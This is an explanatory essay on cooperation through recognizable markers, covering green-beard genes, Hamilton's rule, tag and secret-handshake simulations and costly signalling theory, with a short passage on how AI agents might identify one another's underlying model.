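# Cooperation through recognizable markers: green-beard genes, tag simulations and the identity of AI agents

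## What marker-based cooperation is

In marker-based cooperation, individuals help those who carry some recognizable trait and withhold help from those who do not. The trait, or marker, can be a protein on the surface of a cell, an accent, a style of dress or the name of an AI model. Neither party needs to have met the other before or to know how the other has treated anyone else. Much of the research concerns whether such cooperation can last, because an individual that carries the marker but gives no help seems to gain the most.

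### Hamilton's supergene and Dawkins's green beard

The idea comes from evolutionary biology. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, was working out how finely animals might aim their help at relatives. Among chicks in a nest up a tree, Hamilton noted, relationship does not vary, so no chick gains by sorting near relatives from distant ones. One distinction would still pay. Some nestmates have inherited the gene that causes helping and some have not, and a chick that could tell them apart could spend its help entirely on carriers of the gene. For this to happen Hamilton supposed "something like a supergene" (in effect a cluster of genes inherited as a unit) with three effects:

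- a marker, meaning some feature that others can perceive;
- recognition, meaning the ability to perceive that feature in others;
- favourable treatment of those who have it.

Hamilton admitted that this might sound improbable, but he replied that the same objection would count against assortative mating, the tendency of like to mate with like, which has plainly evolved, probably many times. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the three effects would never occur together, since assortative mating also needs a visible trait and a matching response to it. It answers the worry about cheats less well. An animal that displays a helper's marker without helping still receives help, whereas an animal that has the trait but not the mating preference gains no obvious advantage, because choosing a similar mate is not a gift.

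Hamilton also saw that the same mechanism could direct harm. An individual drawn to others like itself when it has benefits to give could be drawn to those unlike itself in a fight or a robbery.

Twelve years later, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that makes its carriers grow a green beard and behave altruistically towards anyone else with one. Biologists have called such genes green-beard genes ever since, and they use "false beard" for a cheat that has the beard but doesn't help. In the short primer *The greenbeard effect*, Gardner doubts that Hamilton meant the supergene as a prediction about real organisms. Its main purpose was to show that altruism can evolve through genetic similarity alone, whether or not the individuals are family. Biologists have since described a few real cases, mostly in microbes.

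Gardner adds that the marker and the helping need only occur together more often than chance would predict, so that an individual with the beard is likely to be a helper. They need not come from one gene, or even from neighbouring genes on a chromosome. Cooperation depends on this statistical linkage, and anything that weakens it allows false beards, individuals that carry the marker but don't help.

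### Two games

The donation game, the simplest encounter that biologists and economists use, shows why helping strangers needs explaining. A donor can give up c to provide the other party with a larger benefit b. In a well-known simulation, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, set b at 1 and c at 0.1, so each donation left the pair better off by 0.9 but the donor worse off by 0.1. If the two will never meet again and nobody else is watching, refusing is always the better choice for the donor.

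The problem remains when both parties choose at once, because each then faces a prisoner's dilemma. The upper half of the table below shows the payoffs. A player whose partner donates gets 0.9 by donating and 1 by refusing. A player whose partner refuses loses 0.1 by donating and nothing by refusing. Refusing is better by c in both cases, even though two donors do far better than two refusers.

| Game and own choice | Payoff if the partner cooperates | Payoff if the partner does not |
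|---|---|---|
| Donation game: donate | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Donation game: refuse | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination game: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Coordination game: hold back | 1 | 1 |

The lower half shows a coordination game. Suppose two hunters can bring down a deer only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to go after the deer does best by joining in, for a payoff of 3 rather than 1. A hunter who expects the other to go after a hare does best by doing the same, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Each wants to match the other, so neither gains by defecting on a partner they expect to cooperate.

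A marker can produce cooperation much more easily in the coordination game, where it only has to give both hunters the same expectation. Once carriers of a badge expect each other to cooperate, none has a reason to do anything else. In the donation game, even if a marker guaranteed that the partner would donate, refusing would still yield 0.1 more than donating. Results about markers in one kind of game therefore do not carry over to the other, and it is worth checking which game any claim that markers produce cooperation is based on.

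How, then, could a green beard ever spread in a donation game? The answer is that natural selection compares the average results of whole types over many encounters, and a marker changes who receives the help. Consider a large population that mixes at random, with a fraction p of helpers. If the helpers donate to everybody, then everybody, helper or not, receives pb on average, and the helpers are behind by the c they pay out each time. If instead they carry a beard and donate only to other beards, they meet one another in a fraction p of encounters and average p(b − c), while everyone else gets nothing. Gardner and West (2009), in *Greenbeards*, derive the same quantity for a green beard of this kind. With Riolo and colleagues' values and helpers at a fifth of the population, indiscriminate helpers average 0.1 against 0.2 for the refusers, and bearded helpers average 0.18 against zero. (A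 false beard in the second population would average 0.2, which is the whole difficulty.)

Agents can also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without markers. Partners who meet repeatedly can repay help and punish refusals to help, and where reputations spread, an agent that helps one party can later receive help from another. Both mechanisms require memory, or at least reports from third parties. Markers attracted attention because they seemed to require neither, since an agent would only have to look at a stranger.

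### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection favours a gene for helping when rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the recipient to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. This condition, Hamilton's rule, comes from the model in Hamilton's *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964). Relatedness measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the helping gene. If a fifth of a population carries the gene and three fifths of recipients do, r is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or one half, the usual figure for full siblings, and the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Only relatedness at the helping gene matters, so two green beards can be unrelated at every other gene and still have an r of 1. Selection then favours helping whenever b is larger than c.

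### Green beards and kin recognition

Many animals treat others according to a trait they can see or smell, without having anything like a green-beard gene. The trait is usually a clue to kinship. Hamilton described how this could work where animals seldom move far from their birthplace. Neighbours there tend to be relatives, and relatives tend to look alike, so an animal that was gentler with familiar-looking rivals would on average be sparing its own kin. He guessed that among resident, territorial birds, the fiercest fights would be between rivals with the most noticeable differences in plumage and song, but he did not know whether much evidence of this existed.

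Dawkins called one version of this the armpit effect, in which an individual compares another's trait with its own and treats a match as a sign of kinship. Gardner and West give the example of a rule to be kind to neighbours who smell like oneself. The rule works because neighbours with the same smell are probably close relatives, who are likely to share genes of every sort, including the gene for helping. The gene for helping needs no particular connection with a gene that affects smell.

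The csa gene of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* makes cells stick to each other. Cells that have it stream together and build a fruiting body, the structure that carries their spores, while cells without it get left out. Here the helping gene itself sorts the cells, whether or not they share a recent ancestor. According to Gardner and West, a green beard produces high relatedness at one spot in the genome and anything closely linked to it, whereas kin recognition produces fairly high relatedness nearly everywhere.

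Green-beard cooperation and kin recognition by markers can look identical from outside, since in both an individual helps those who match, but they need different conditions for the help to reach the right recipients. *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags* (Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, 2004) describes a simulation in which each agent had one of four scents and two genes, one governing help to agents of the same scent and the other governing help to agents of a different scent. These traits were inherited separately, so nothing tied the scent to the helping. Agents played a one-off prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid, and offspring settled as near as possible to their parents. By the end, about 77% of agents helped their own scent and refused the others. When offspring were instead scattered at random, or agents interacted at random, fewer than 2%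 discriminated in this way and cooperation almost disappeared. The scent was useful only while it was evidence of common descent. A true green beard would have survived the scattering, at least until agents appeared that had the marker but didn't help.

If a marker works in a simulation or in the field because its carriers are relatives or neighbours, the result is as much about kinship and proximity as about markers, and we should not expect it to hold among strangers.

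### From genes to people and machines

The idea spread beyond biology largely through the computer scientist John Holland, who in 1993 circulated a Santa Fe Institute working paper on how labels, or tags, affect social interactions. "Tag" has since been the usual word for a marker in simulations. Holland's tags were visible features with no built-in meaning, but he proposed that they could acquire one. If agents deal mostly with others that share their tag, and successful agents pass on both their tag and their way of behaving, then a tag that began as an arbitrary label comes to predict what its carriers will do. Holland applied this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where tags could help tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) to spread by bringing its users together.

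Holland came to see tags as one of three basic mechanisms found in all complex adaptive systems, along with internal models and building blocks, according to Smith and Bedau's account of his book *Hidden Order* (1995). Such systems are usually taken to include ecosystems and economies.

Riolo and colleagues then simulated agents that had little chance of meeting the same partner again. An agent donated whenever a stranger's tag was close enough to its own. They suggested that the same logic could apply to people, with accents or hats of a particular colour as the tags. Such tags do not have to be inherited, because the step in which successful agents leave more offspring can also be read as learning, where each agent compares itself with another and copies the other's tag and behaviour if the other has done better.

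Markers differ, however, in how much the individual controls them. Axelrod and colleagues define a tag as a fixed expression of an individual's genes and contrast it with a signal, which the individual controls. A cell's surface protein is therefore a tag, while a person's hat is closer to a signal because anyone can put one on. An accent can also be acquired, though learning it takes more work.

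AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks, and they increasingly deal with one another. Their markers range from easy to hard to fake. An agent can state the name of the model it runs on, but any agent can easily make that claim falsely. It may also write in a recognizable style, or present a cryptographically signed statement of the software on its machine, which is much harder to fake. Two agents running the same model share everything the model has learned, much as two cells of a clone share their genes, but they may still behave differently because their operators can give them opposite instructions.

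Whether the marker is a protein, a hat or a model name, one has to ask how hard it is to fake and whether it predicts how its carrier will behave. Researchers have given four answers to whether cooperation based on markers can last. The most pessimistic is that cheats make any marker useless, because those who carry it and give nothing do better than those who give. This is Gardner's main reason for expecting green beards to be rare. Others reply that some markers cannot be separated from the behaviour, as with a protein that lets cells recognize each other by sticking together. A third answer, drawn more from the economics of signalling than from genetics, is that a marker lasts when a cheat would lose more by faking it than it would gain from the help. The fourth, which draws on simulations like that of Riolo and colleagues, is that cheats eventually defeat every marker, but cooperation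 survives because new markers keep replacing the old ones.

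## The view that cheats destroy any marker

Dawkins thought the green beard possible but unlikely. In *The Selfish Gene* he wrote that a gene for green beards could just as easily cause ingrowing toenails as kindness to the green-bearded. Hamilton's supergene was even less likely to arise, since it had to have three effects. But this objection is about how a green beard would start. Bearded helpers do better than everyone else until cheats appear, so the gene needs to arise only once, and evolution has had a long time for that to happen.

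The more serious objection applies to a green beard that already exists and is doing well. Hamilton came close to it in his 1964 paper when he asked why single-celled organisms that reproduce by cloning compete so much, although clones should be perfect altruists towards each other. Part of his answer was that a new selfish mutant has no relatives that share the mutation. It gains at once, and the damage it later does to its own kind only slows its spread. For green beards, Gardner and West trace the argument to Dawkins's book and to a paper of the same year by the biologist John Maynard Smith.

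### How false beards take over

Take a large population whose members meet at random and can each donate to the other. A fraction x are bearded helpers, a fraction y are false beards, and the rest have no beard and give nothing. A helper receives b when it meets another helper, and it pays c when it meets any beard, true or false. The average payoffs per encounter are therefore:

- helper: bx − c(x + y)
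- false beard: bx
- unmarked: 0

The false beard's payoff exceeds the helper's by c(x + y), which is exactly what the helper gives up by helping. This difference doesn't depend on the benefit b, so making the help more valuable doesn't close it. A larger b only slows the takeover, because the same difference is then a smaller part of everyone's payoff.

Suppose b = 3, c = 1, x = 0.98 and y = 0.01, so that one individual in a hundred is a cheat and one in a hundred has no beard. A helper's average payoff is 2.94 − 0.99 = 1.95, and a false beard's is 2.94. Suppose also that each individual leaves offspring in proportion to one plus its payoff, as in Gardner and West's model, and that the offspring copy their parent exactly.

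| Generation | Helpers | False beards | Unmarked | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.94 |
| 5 | 95.8% | 4.2% | under 0.1% | 1.92 |
| 10 | 82.9% | 17.1% | under 0.1% | 1.66 |
| 15 | 39.3% | 60.7% | under 0.1% | 0.79 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 0.00 |

Very little seems to happen for the first five generations. Helpers gain slightly in the first, reaching 98.3%, because they are still displacing the unmarked. Hamilton's rule explains both this gain and the later collapse. At the start, a bearded recipient is a little more likely than average to be a helper, so relatedness at the helping gene is just under one half. This makes rb about 1.5, against a cost of 1. One generation later, relatedness is 0.2 and rb is only 0.6, because almost everyone left has the beard and it no longer distinguishes one individual from another.

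By generation 20 everyone has a beard and practically nobody helps. Cooperation can't restart around the same beard, because a new bearded helper would lose c at every meeting and get nothing back.

### Mutation and recombination

A false beard can arise when a mutation disables the helping but leaves the beard intact. Such mutations are rare in any one gene. Hamilton used a rate of one in 100,000 per generation in his calculation about clones.

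Sexual reproduction can produce false beards much faster than mutation does if separate genes control the beard and the helping. Suppose the two genes are on different chromosomes, each individual has one copy of each, and a bearded helper mates with an unmarked refuser. On average, a quarter of their offspring inherit the beard from one parent and the refusal from the other, through a reshuffling called recombination. If the genes are neighbours on one chromosome, so that only 1% of offspring carry a reshuffled pair, 1 in 200 will be false beards, which is still 500 times the mutation rate. Across the whole population, random mating halves the association between beard and helping every generation if the genes are on different chromosomes, and about every 69 generations if they are these close neighbours.

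Recombination does no harm when two true green beards mate, because every combination of their genes gives a bearded helper. It is therefore mostly a danger while helpers and non-helpers are both in the population. Mutation remains a danger even after the green beard has spread to everyone.

Gardner expects green beards to be rare for this reason, but relatively more common in organisms that reproduce asexually. The few known cases, mostly in microbes, fit this expectation but support it less strongly than they seem to. As Gardner and West point out, a helping green beard that succeeds spreads to every member of the population, after which its help looks indiscriminate. Biologists could easily overlook such a gene. Microbes are also the easiest organisms in which to knock out a gene and see what changes.

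Gardner and West raise the same objection to several theories of human cooperation. One theory holds that cooperators differ from cheats in some observable way, such as smiling and laughing more. Another treats cooperation and the punishment of cheats as completely linked, so that anyone who cooperates can be identified as a punisher. In both cases, Gardner and West see no reason why people could not show the outward sign without the costly behaviour.

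### Robson's secret handshake

The same argument works without genes. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, began with a population stuck in an inferior outcome, such as one in which everybody defects in the prisoner's dilemma. A mutant then appears that sends a signal nobody has used before, which Robson called a secret handshake. It cooperates with anyone who sends the signal back and defects against everyone else. The mutant does as well against the old population as its members do against each other, and it gets the payoff of mutual cooperation with its own kind, so it spreads.

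A second mutant can then give the handshake and defect anyway. This mutant is effectively a false beard, and it beats the honest handshakers for the same reason. Robson concluded that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a population may reach the better outcome "temporarily but not permanently".

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) follows the cycle a step further by assuming that sending the signal or checking for it slightly lowers a player's payoff. The first handshakers can invade only if there are enough of them for the gains from cooperating with each other to outweigh both losses. Defecting handshakers then replace them. Once nobody cooperates, the signal brings no benefit, so defectors who neither send it nor check for it take over, and the population returns to its starting state. The loss in payoff keeps the signal out of use between cycles. If there were a fixed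 number of signals and using them didn't lower payoffs, the original defectors might already be sending all of them at random, and mutants would have no secret handshake to use.

The cycle can keep restarting if there is a supply of different handshakes. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) calculated that as mutations become vanishingly rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. The published version has a weaker statement, that it occurs a positive fraction of the time. Their simulations with more frequent mutation sometimes produced long cooperative spells, especially where mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and cheating a cooperator added little to the cheat's payoff. In this model, cheats do destroy each handshake, but cooperation doesn't necessarily disappear for good.

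Heller and Mohlin also describe a case in which cooperation lasts. Each player sees at least two of a partner's past actions, and defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. The handshake gets cooperation started. Players who judge partners by their record then replace those who check the handshake, and finally players stop sending it. Cooperation is stable by then, but reputation is holding it up and the marker has gone out of use. (The donation game is on the borderline, since refusing saves the same c whatever the partner does, and there Heller and Mohlin find that only defection is evolutionarily stable.)

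### Why the handshake works better in a coordination game

If the deer and hare hunters described earlier all hunt hares, each gets a payoff of 1. Handshakers who enter this population hunt deer with one another, for 3 each, and hares with everyone else. If they make up a fraction x of the population, they average 1 + 2x while the rest get 1, so they spread, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma.

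This time the cheat gains nothing. A hunter who gives the handshake and then goes after a hare gets 1, but would have got 3 by keeping the promise. If cheats make up a fraction y of the population, handshakers average 1 + 2x − y, because some are left alone with the deer and get nothing. The handshakers still stay ahead unless cheats outnumber them by more than two to one, so a few cheats can't invade. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), also by Heller and Mohlin, gives the general condition for the first step. Handshakers can invade a population that isn't already playing efficiently if it does not see their signal or gains nothing from seeing it.

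Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated both games with the same agents. They paired 1,800 agents at random. Each agent inherited a tendency to send some of 100 signals and a rule for which signals to answer with cooperation. Cooperation became nearly universal in the coordination game. It also survived in the prisoner's dilemma, but defection was more common, and in the typical encounter one agent cooperated and the other exploited it.

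The signals may have contributed less to the first result than it seems. With the payoffs Abolhasani and colleagues used, cooperating is the better choice when more than a third of partners cooperate, so a population that started half cooperative would reach the same result without signals.

Their result for the prisoner's dilemma is stronger evidence against the pessimists' view, because some cooperation lasted even though the agents mixed at random and could cheat. To find out why, Abolhasani and colleagues wrote equations without linkage, meaning that the signal an agent sends has no statistical connection with how it responds to others. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then fell towards zero. When they added a bonus for rare signals, partial cooperation came back. They set the size of the bonus by hand, so this shows that a short period of safety for new signals would be enough to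 explain the simulation. It leaves open whether anything else contributed, but no single signal stayed safe for long.

### Are green beards outlaws?

Some biologists added another reason for pessimism. A green-beard gene makes its carrier give up some of its own reproductive success to help individuals who share that gene but may share few others. This also reduces the spread of the carrier's other genes, apparently without benefiting them. Selection should then favour any gene elsewhere in the genome that suppresses the green-beard gene, which would make the green-beard gene an "outlaw", a gene in conflict with the rest of the genome.

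Gardner and West tested this by imagining a suppressor gene in a population where everyone has the green beard. If the suppressor removes both the beard and the helping, its carrier saves c but no longer receives help. With b = 3 and c = 1, the carrier's payoff falls from 2 to 0, so selection works against the suppressor. If the suppressor removes only the helping, its carrier is a false beard, and selection favours it at every frequency. But selection would equally favour a mutation in the green-beard gene itself that had the same effect. In both cases selection acts in the same direction wherever in the genome the change occurs, so there is no conflict between genes.

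In *Are greenbeards intragenomic outlaws?*, Biernaskie, West and Gardner (2011) used population-genetic models with different genes controlling the trait and reached the same answer in many cases. They found an exception when the individuals who meet are kin. A full sibling without a beard lacks the green-beard gene, so that gene gains nothing by helping it. The helper's other genes each have an even chance of being in the sibling, so a benefit of 3 to the sibling is worth 1.5 to them, more than the cost of 1. Selection on those genes can therefore favour helping the sibling. This is a real conflict, but the other genes favour more help, whereas in the original objection they suppress it.

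As a theory of conflict, the outlaw objection therefore adds little to the false-beard argument. It does show that putting the beard and the helping in a single gene doesn't fully protect against cheats, because a mutation anywhere in the genome that switches off only the helping would also produce a false beard.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation assumes that the beard does not lower a false beard's payoff. If it lowered false beards' payoff by k and left helpers' payoff unchanged, false beards would average bx − k, and helpers would do better whenever k was larger than c(x + y). With c = 1 and nearly everyone bearded, k would have to be about 1 or more. If the beard lowered both payoffs equally, the gap between them would not change.

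The derivation also assumes that an individual with the beard can either help or refuse. If whatever produces the beard also causes the helping, y stays at zero and the invasion never begins. Some models have excluded false beards only because their rules don't allow them, which was Roberts and Sherratt's complaint about the simulation by Riolo and colleagues.

Finally, the argument assumes that the population mixes at random. Suppose instead that individuals meet their own type with probability r and a random member of the population the rest of the time. Once everyone has a beard, helpers do better than false beards by rb − c, which is Hamilton's rule again. With b = 3 and c = 1, helpers survive if r is above one third. The beard makes no difference when everyone has one, because helpers who gave to everybody would do just as well. This formula overstates the advantage of helping in real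 populations, where relatives who live close together also compete for the same space. In the model of scattered local groups that Gardner and West used, this competition cancels the advantage of helping neighbours indiscriminately.

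## The view that some markers cannot be separated from the behaviour

A false beard can take over only if a mutation can remove the helping and leave the beard. Theorists have often ruled this out by assumption. Trubenová and Hager (2019), in *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, explain that the usual account puts the marker and the altruism in one gene, or in a few very tightly linked genes, because otherwise cheats would take over. This assumption gives no reason to think that cheats are absent in nature.

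### One molecule with both jobs

The evolutionary biologist David Haig offered such a reason in *Gestational drive and the green-bearded placenta* (1996). He argued that biologists had dismissed green beards because they were imagining sophisticated perception and complex behaviour. Cells need neither, because some proteins on a cell's surface stick to copies of themselves on other cells. Haig was interested in pregnancy, where tissues of the mother and the fetus touch and can have active copies of the same gene, but the argument applies to any cells that stick together.

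Suppose that cells survive better in a clump, and that a cell making a sticky protein holds on to any other cell that makes it. The protein is the marker, the binding is the recognition, and keeping the other cell in the clump is the help. A mutant that stops making the protein saves the resources needed to make it, but then nothing holds it in the clump, while a mutant that still makes the protein still holds its neighbours. Neither mutant shows the marker without giving the help, so a takeover by false beards never begins.

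In 2003 David Queller and colleagues reported that csa, an adhesion gene in the social amoeba, produces both the marker and the cooperative behaviour. Gardner and West take this gene, along with a similar one in yeast, as support for Haig's view.

The argument is weaker if the protein binds to something other than itself. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (Wu and Han, 2026) describes a protein that binds to a sugar on the surface of other cells. Cells without the gene presumably have the sugar too. Some of them got into the clumps and reduced the carriers' growth, but they did not take over.

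The view also applies only to the help that the adhesion protein itself gives. After the amoebae have gathered, some of them die to form the stalk that holds up the others' spores. A cell could stick to its neighbours normally and still avoid becoming part of the stalk, and the adhesion protein would not prevent this.

### Four kinds of green beard

Gardner and West point out that Dawkins described only one of four possible kinds of green beard. The gene can make its carriers help other carriers or harm non-carriers. In both cases it can be facultative, meaning that carriers act only when they meet the right sort of partner, or obligate, meaning that they act in every encounter and the partner's genes determine whether the action has any effect.

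- **Facultative helping:** a carrier helps other carriers and does nothing for anyone else. Sticky cells belong here.
- **Obligate helping:** a carrier always pays to produce something useful, but only carriers can use it. One bacterium, for example, makes plants produce a food that only carriers can digest.
- **Facultative harming:** a carrier attacks non-carriers and leaves other carriers alone, as when fire ant workers kill queens that lack the workers' gene.
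- **Obligate harming:** a carrier releases a poison whoever is nearby, and other carriers are immune to it.

Suppose a fraction p of a large, well-mixed population has the gene. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, as before. Harming lowers the attacker's payoff by a and the victim's by d.

| Kind | Carrier's average payoff | Non-carrier's average payoff | The gene spreads if | Example |
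|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facultative helping | p(b − c) | 0 | b/c > 1 | b/c = 5: at any p |
| Obligate helping | pb − c | 0 | b/c > 1/p | b/c = 5: p above 0.2 |
| Facultative harming | −(1 − p)a | −pd | d/a > (1 − p)/p | d/a = 4: p above 0.2 |
| Obligate harming | −a | −pd | d/a > 1/p | d/a = 4: p above 0.25 |

An obligate helper loses c in every encounter but gains b only when it meets another carrier, which happens with probability p, so the trait can spread only if pb exceeds c. Facultative helpers don't face this threshold because they lose c only when they meet a carrier, and in those encounters they also gain b.

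The two harming kinds benefit nobody in absolute terms, but the gene spreads when its carriers lose less than non-carriers. With a = 1 and d = 4, facultative attackers in a population with 10% carriers lose 0.9 on average, while non-carriers lose 0.4. With 30% carriers, attackers lose 0.7 and non-carriers lose 1.2. As the gene becomes more common, carriers find fewer victims and each non-carrier meets more attackers. With 80% carriers, the gene would spread even if an attack harmed the attacker almost four times as much as it harmed the victim.

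These conditions compare carriers with individuals that lack the whole gene, and leave out false beards. They therefore hold only while the marker and the behaviour stay together, which is less certain for some kinds than for others. A poisoner's false beard is immune but makes no poison, so it saves *a* in every encounter. Bruce, Barona-Gómez and Hoskisson (2026), in *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis*, note that in *Streptomyces*, soil bacteria that make many of our antibiotics, resistance genes can occur apart from the genes for making the antibiotic. Many strains resist antibiotics they do not produce.

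### Negative relatedness

Harming someone at a loss to oneself can be consistent with Hamilton's rule (rb > c), because relatedness compares the recipient with the population average and so can be negative.

If a fifth of the population carries the gene and none of the victims do, the formula used earlier for siblings gives a victim's relatedness as (0 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or −0.25. The benefit to the victim is −4, so relatedness times benefit is 1. This equals the attacker's cost, which is why 0.2 is the threshold for facultative harming in the table. In general, if a fraction p of the population carries the gene, a victim's relatedness is −p/(1 − p), which is −1 when p is 0.5 and −9 when p is 0.9.

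The reason is that individuals compete, so a victim's loss leaves more room for the rest of the population, whose members are more likely than the victim to carry the gene. If the gene is rare, they are only slightly more likely to carry it, and the attacker gains almost nothing for what it gives up.

Queller argued in 1984 that Hamilton's rule does not cover green beards, because the average relatedness between partners in a well-mixed population is zero. Gardner and West reply that the average should include only the individuals who receive the help or harm. Relatedness is then 1 for helping and negative for harming, and Hamilton's rule gives the same conditions as comparing the payoffs directly.

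### How a rare green beard gets started

Three of the four kinds can spread only above a threshold frequency, and a new mutation begins far below it. The first obligate helper loses *c* in every encounter and almost never meets anyone who can return the help. The first attackers of either harming kind lose *a* in nearly every encounter, while most of their competitors never meet an attacker. Selection therefore removes all three. Facultative helping can begin from a single pair of carriers, but its average advantage, *p*(*b* − *c*), is close to zero while the gene is rare, so chance could easily eliminate it.

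But a gene can be common in one place while it is rare overall. Gardner and West model a population divided into patches, with an average of M migrants arriving in each patch every generation. If the patches are large, migration is low and selection is weak, a gene that is vanishingly rare in the whole population can spread if:

- b/c > 2 + 2M for obligate helping;
- d/a > 1 + 2M for facultative harming;
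- d/a > 2 + 2M for obligate harming.

With one migrant every two generations, these thresholds are 3, 2 and 3, and all the examples in the table pass. With two migrants every generation, the thresholds rise to 6, 5 and 6, and none of the examples pass.

With one migrant every two generations, about half of a carrier's neighbours are also carriers, so the earlier formula for the well-mixed case would require a b/c of only 2 for obligate helping. The true figure is 3 because some of those neighbours live in patches that the gene has already filled, where carriers who help each other mostly compete with each other.

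The need for clustering probably limits the three kinds to organisms that stay close to where they were born, at least while the gene is rare.

### Why successful green beards are hard to find

Once a green beard passes its threshold, it usually spreads until everyone has it. Both helping and harming green beards are then hard to detect. A poison does not look like a weapon when everyone is immune to it, and facultative harming stops because there are no non-carriers left to attack.

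Gardner and West argue that biologists have been able to observe some harming green beards because something stops these ones from becoming universal. The fire ant gene is lethal to individuals with two copies, so non-carriers always remain. Among bacteria that poison each other, resistant strains can beat poisoners because they avoid the burden of making poison. Sensitive strains can beat resistant ones because resistance is also a burden, and poisoners beat sensitive strains. Since each type beats one other, as in rock-paper-scissors, all three can persist.

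The known cases are therefore a biased sample, over-representing green beards that something has kept from spreading through the whole population and those in microbes, where researchers can delete the gene to recreate the missing non-carriers. Bruce and colleagues add that a useful gene can spread especially fast in bacteria, which have huge populations, reproduce quickly and pass genes directly to one another, so there is little time to detect a green beard before they all carry it. Even so, we can't infer that hidden green beards are common.

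Deleting a gene shows that carriers would exclude non-carriers if there were any, but it doesn't show whether the gene spread for that reason. Madgwick's thesis, *Evolution of Conditional Cooperation* (2019), raises this doubt about csa, which does not vary among natural strains of the amoeba. In a review included in the thesis, Madgwick, Laurence Belcher and Jason Wolf call for evidence from natural settings that carriers share the gene for some reason other than common ancestry. They find that no candidate yet has conclusive evidence.

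The review treats kin selection as a rival explanation that researchers must first rule out. Gardner counts the green-beard effect as one of three mechanisms of kin selection, alongside recognizing relatives and living near them. They disagree mostly about words, since both draw the same distinction between a green beard and common ancestry.

### Genes that direct help without giving it

Haig's argument works best when a single gene provides both the marker and the help. Madgwick and colleagues call such genes causal, and call genes informative if they only determine who receives help that other genes produce. Of the nine candidates they consider best studied, they class three as causal and six as informative. One of the three causal cases is a poison paired with a separate immunity protein, so only two fit Haig's description, the adhesion genes of the social amoeba and of budding yeast.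 The yeast gene fits only imperfectly, because its protein binds to carbohydrates on other cells and not to itself.

Cheats can arise in more ways if separate genes produce the marker and the response. Another system in the social amoeba uses one protein as a signal and a second as its receptor. According to *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, mutants that lose the receptor cheat, provided their signal matches their partners'. These mutants probably die out when they develop alone, because they produce few spores.

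Madgwick suggests another reason why informative genes might resist cheats. In part of his 1964 discussion, Hamilton described individuals that already have benefits to give and are merely drawn towards others like themselves. A gene that only redirects such help adds no cost. A mutant that had the same marker but helped anyone would receive as much as a true green beard and save nothing, so it would have no advantage. This holds only if the carrier would have given the help anyway. If another mutation could switch the help off completely, the cheat would again save c.

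Gardner and West limit their claim mainly to microbes, where the path from a gene to its effect is short, which leaves fewer ways for a mutation to separate the marker from the help. They think green beards are unlikely to explain cooperation in humans, where we have no reason to expect genes to tie a visible trait to generosity so closely. Madgwick and colleagues agree that green beards are unlikely to work through human thought and behaviour, but they think molecules in large animals could still interact this way, as Haig proposed for the placenta.

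## The view that a marker works if faking it costs too much

Economists and biologists who study signalling accept that a cheat could copy many markers. They ask whether the cheat would lose more by copying a marker than it would gain from the help.

### Diplomas and peacocks

The economic version of this view goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). Employers want diligent workers, but every applicant will claim to be diligent. Employers can use a hard degree to tell applicants apart, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that idle students find it harder to complete. Suppose graduates earn 10 more than other workers, and the effort of the degree is equivalent to losing 6 in earnings for a diligent student and 14 for an idle one. The diligent student gains 4 by taking the degree and the idle student would lose 4, so only the diligent student enrols. Economists call this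 a separating equilibrium, because the two types choose differently and neither would gain by switching. If the effort were equivalent to losing only 8 for the idle student, both would enrol and employers would learn nothing from the degree.

In *Mate Selection* (1975), the biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar proposal about ornaments such as the peacock's tail. He suggested that these ornaments reduce a male's chance of survival, and that females benefit from preferring them because the handicap tests the male's quality. Zahavi later extended the idea to all signals, arguing that they must handicap the signaller to be reliable. This became known as the handicap principle.

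The handicap principle was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which a bigger display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Better males then display more, so females can judge them by it. Grafen took this as proof that Zahavi was right. Penn and Számadó (2019) reply in *The Handicap Principle* that the model supports a different idea, which Zahavi had published separately in 1977. Under the handicap principle, waste makes a signal honest. In Grafen's model, each male puts into the display only as much as he gets back from it, and the signal is honest because a further increase would harm a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. The difference matters for markers because, if honesty required waste, a badge that takes little to produce could never work.

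### Honest members need not pay

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that a badge can be reliable even when honest animals lose nothing by displaying it. In their simplest example, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one without loss, but dies if it advertises more. The threat of death deters exaggeration, so every animal signals its true quality and none suffers the penalty.

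Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived the general condition for honest signals to be stable. Suppose a signal asks for an amount of help z. The sender's payoff is B(z) + T(z), where B is the benefit of the help and T is the signal's every other effect on the payoff. Let ẑ be the amount the receiver would give if it knew the sender's true state. Asking for ẑ is stable if the sender's payoff peaks there, which requires T′(ẑ) = −B′(ẑ), with the total curving downwards on either side. For example, if asking for slightly more than ẑ would raise B at a rate of 3 per unit of help, it must also lower T at a rate of 3 per unit.

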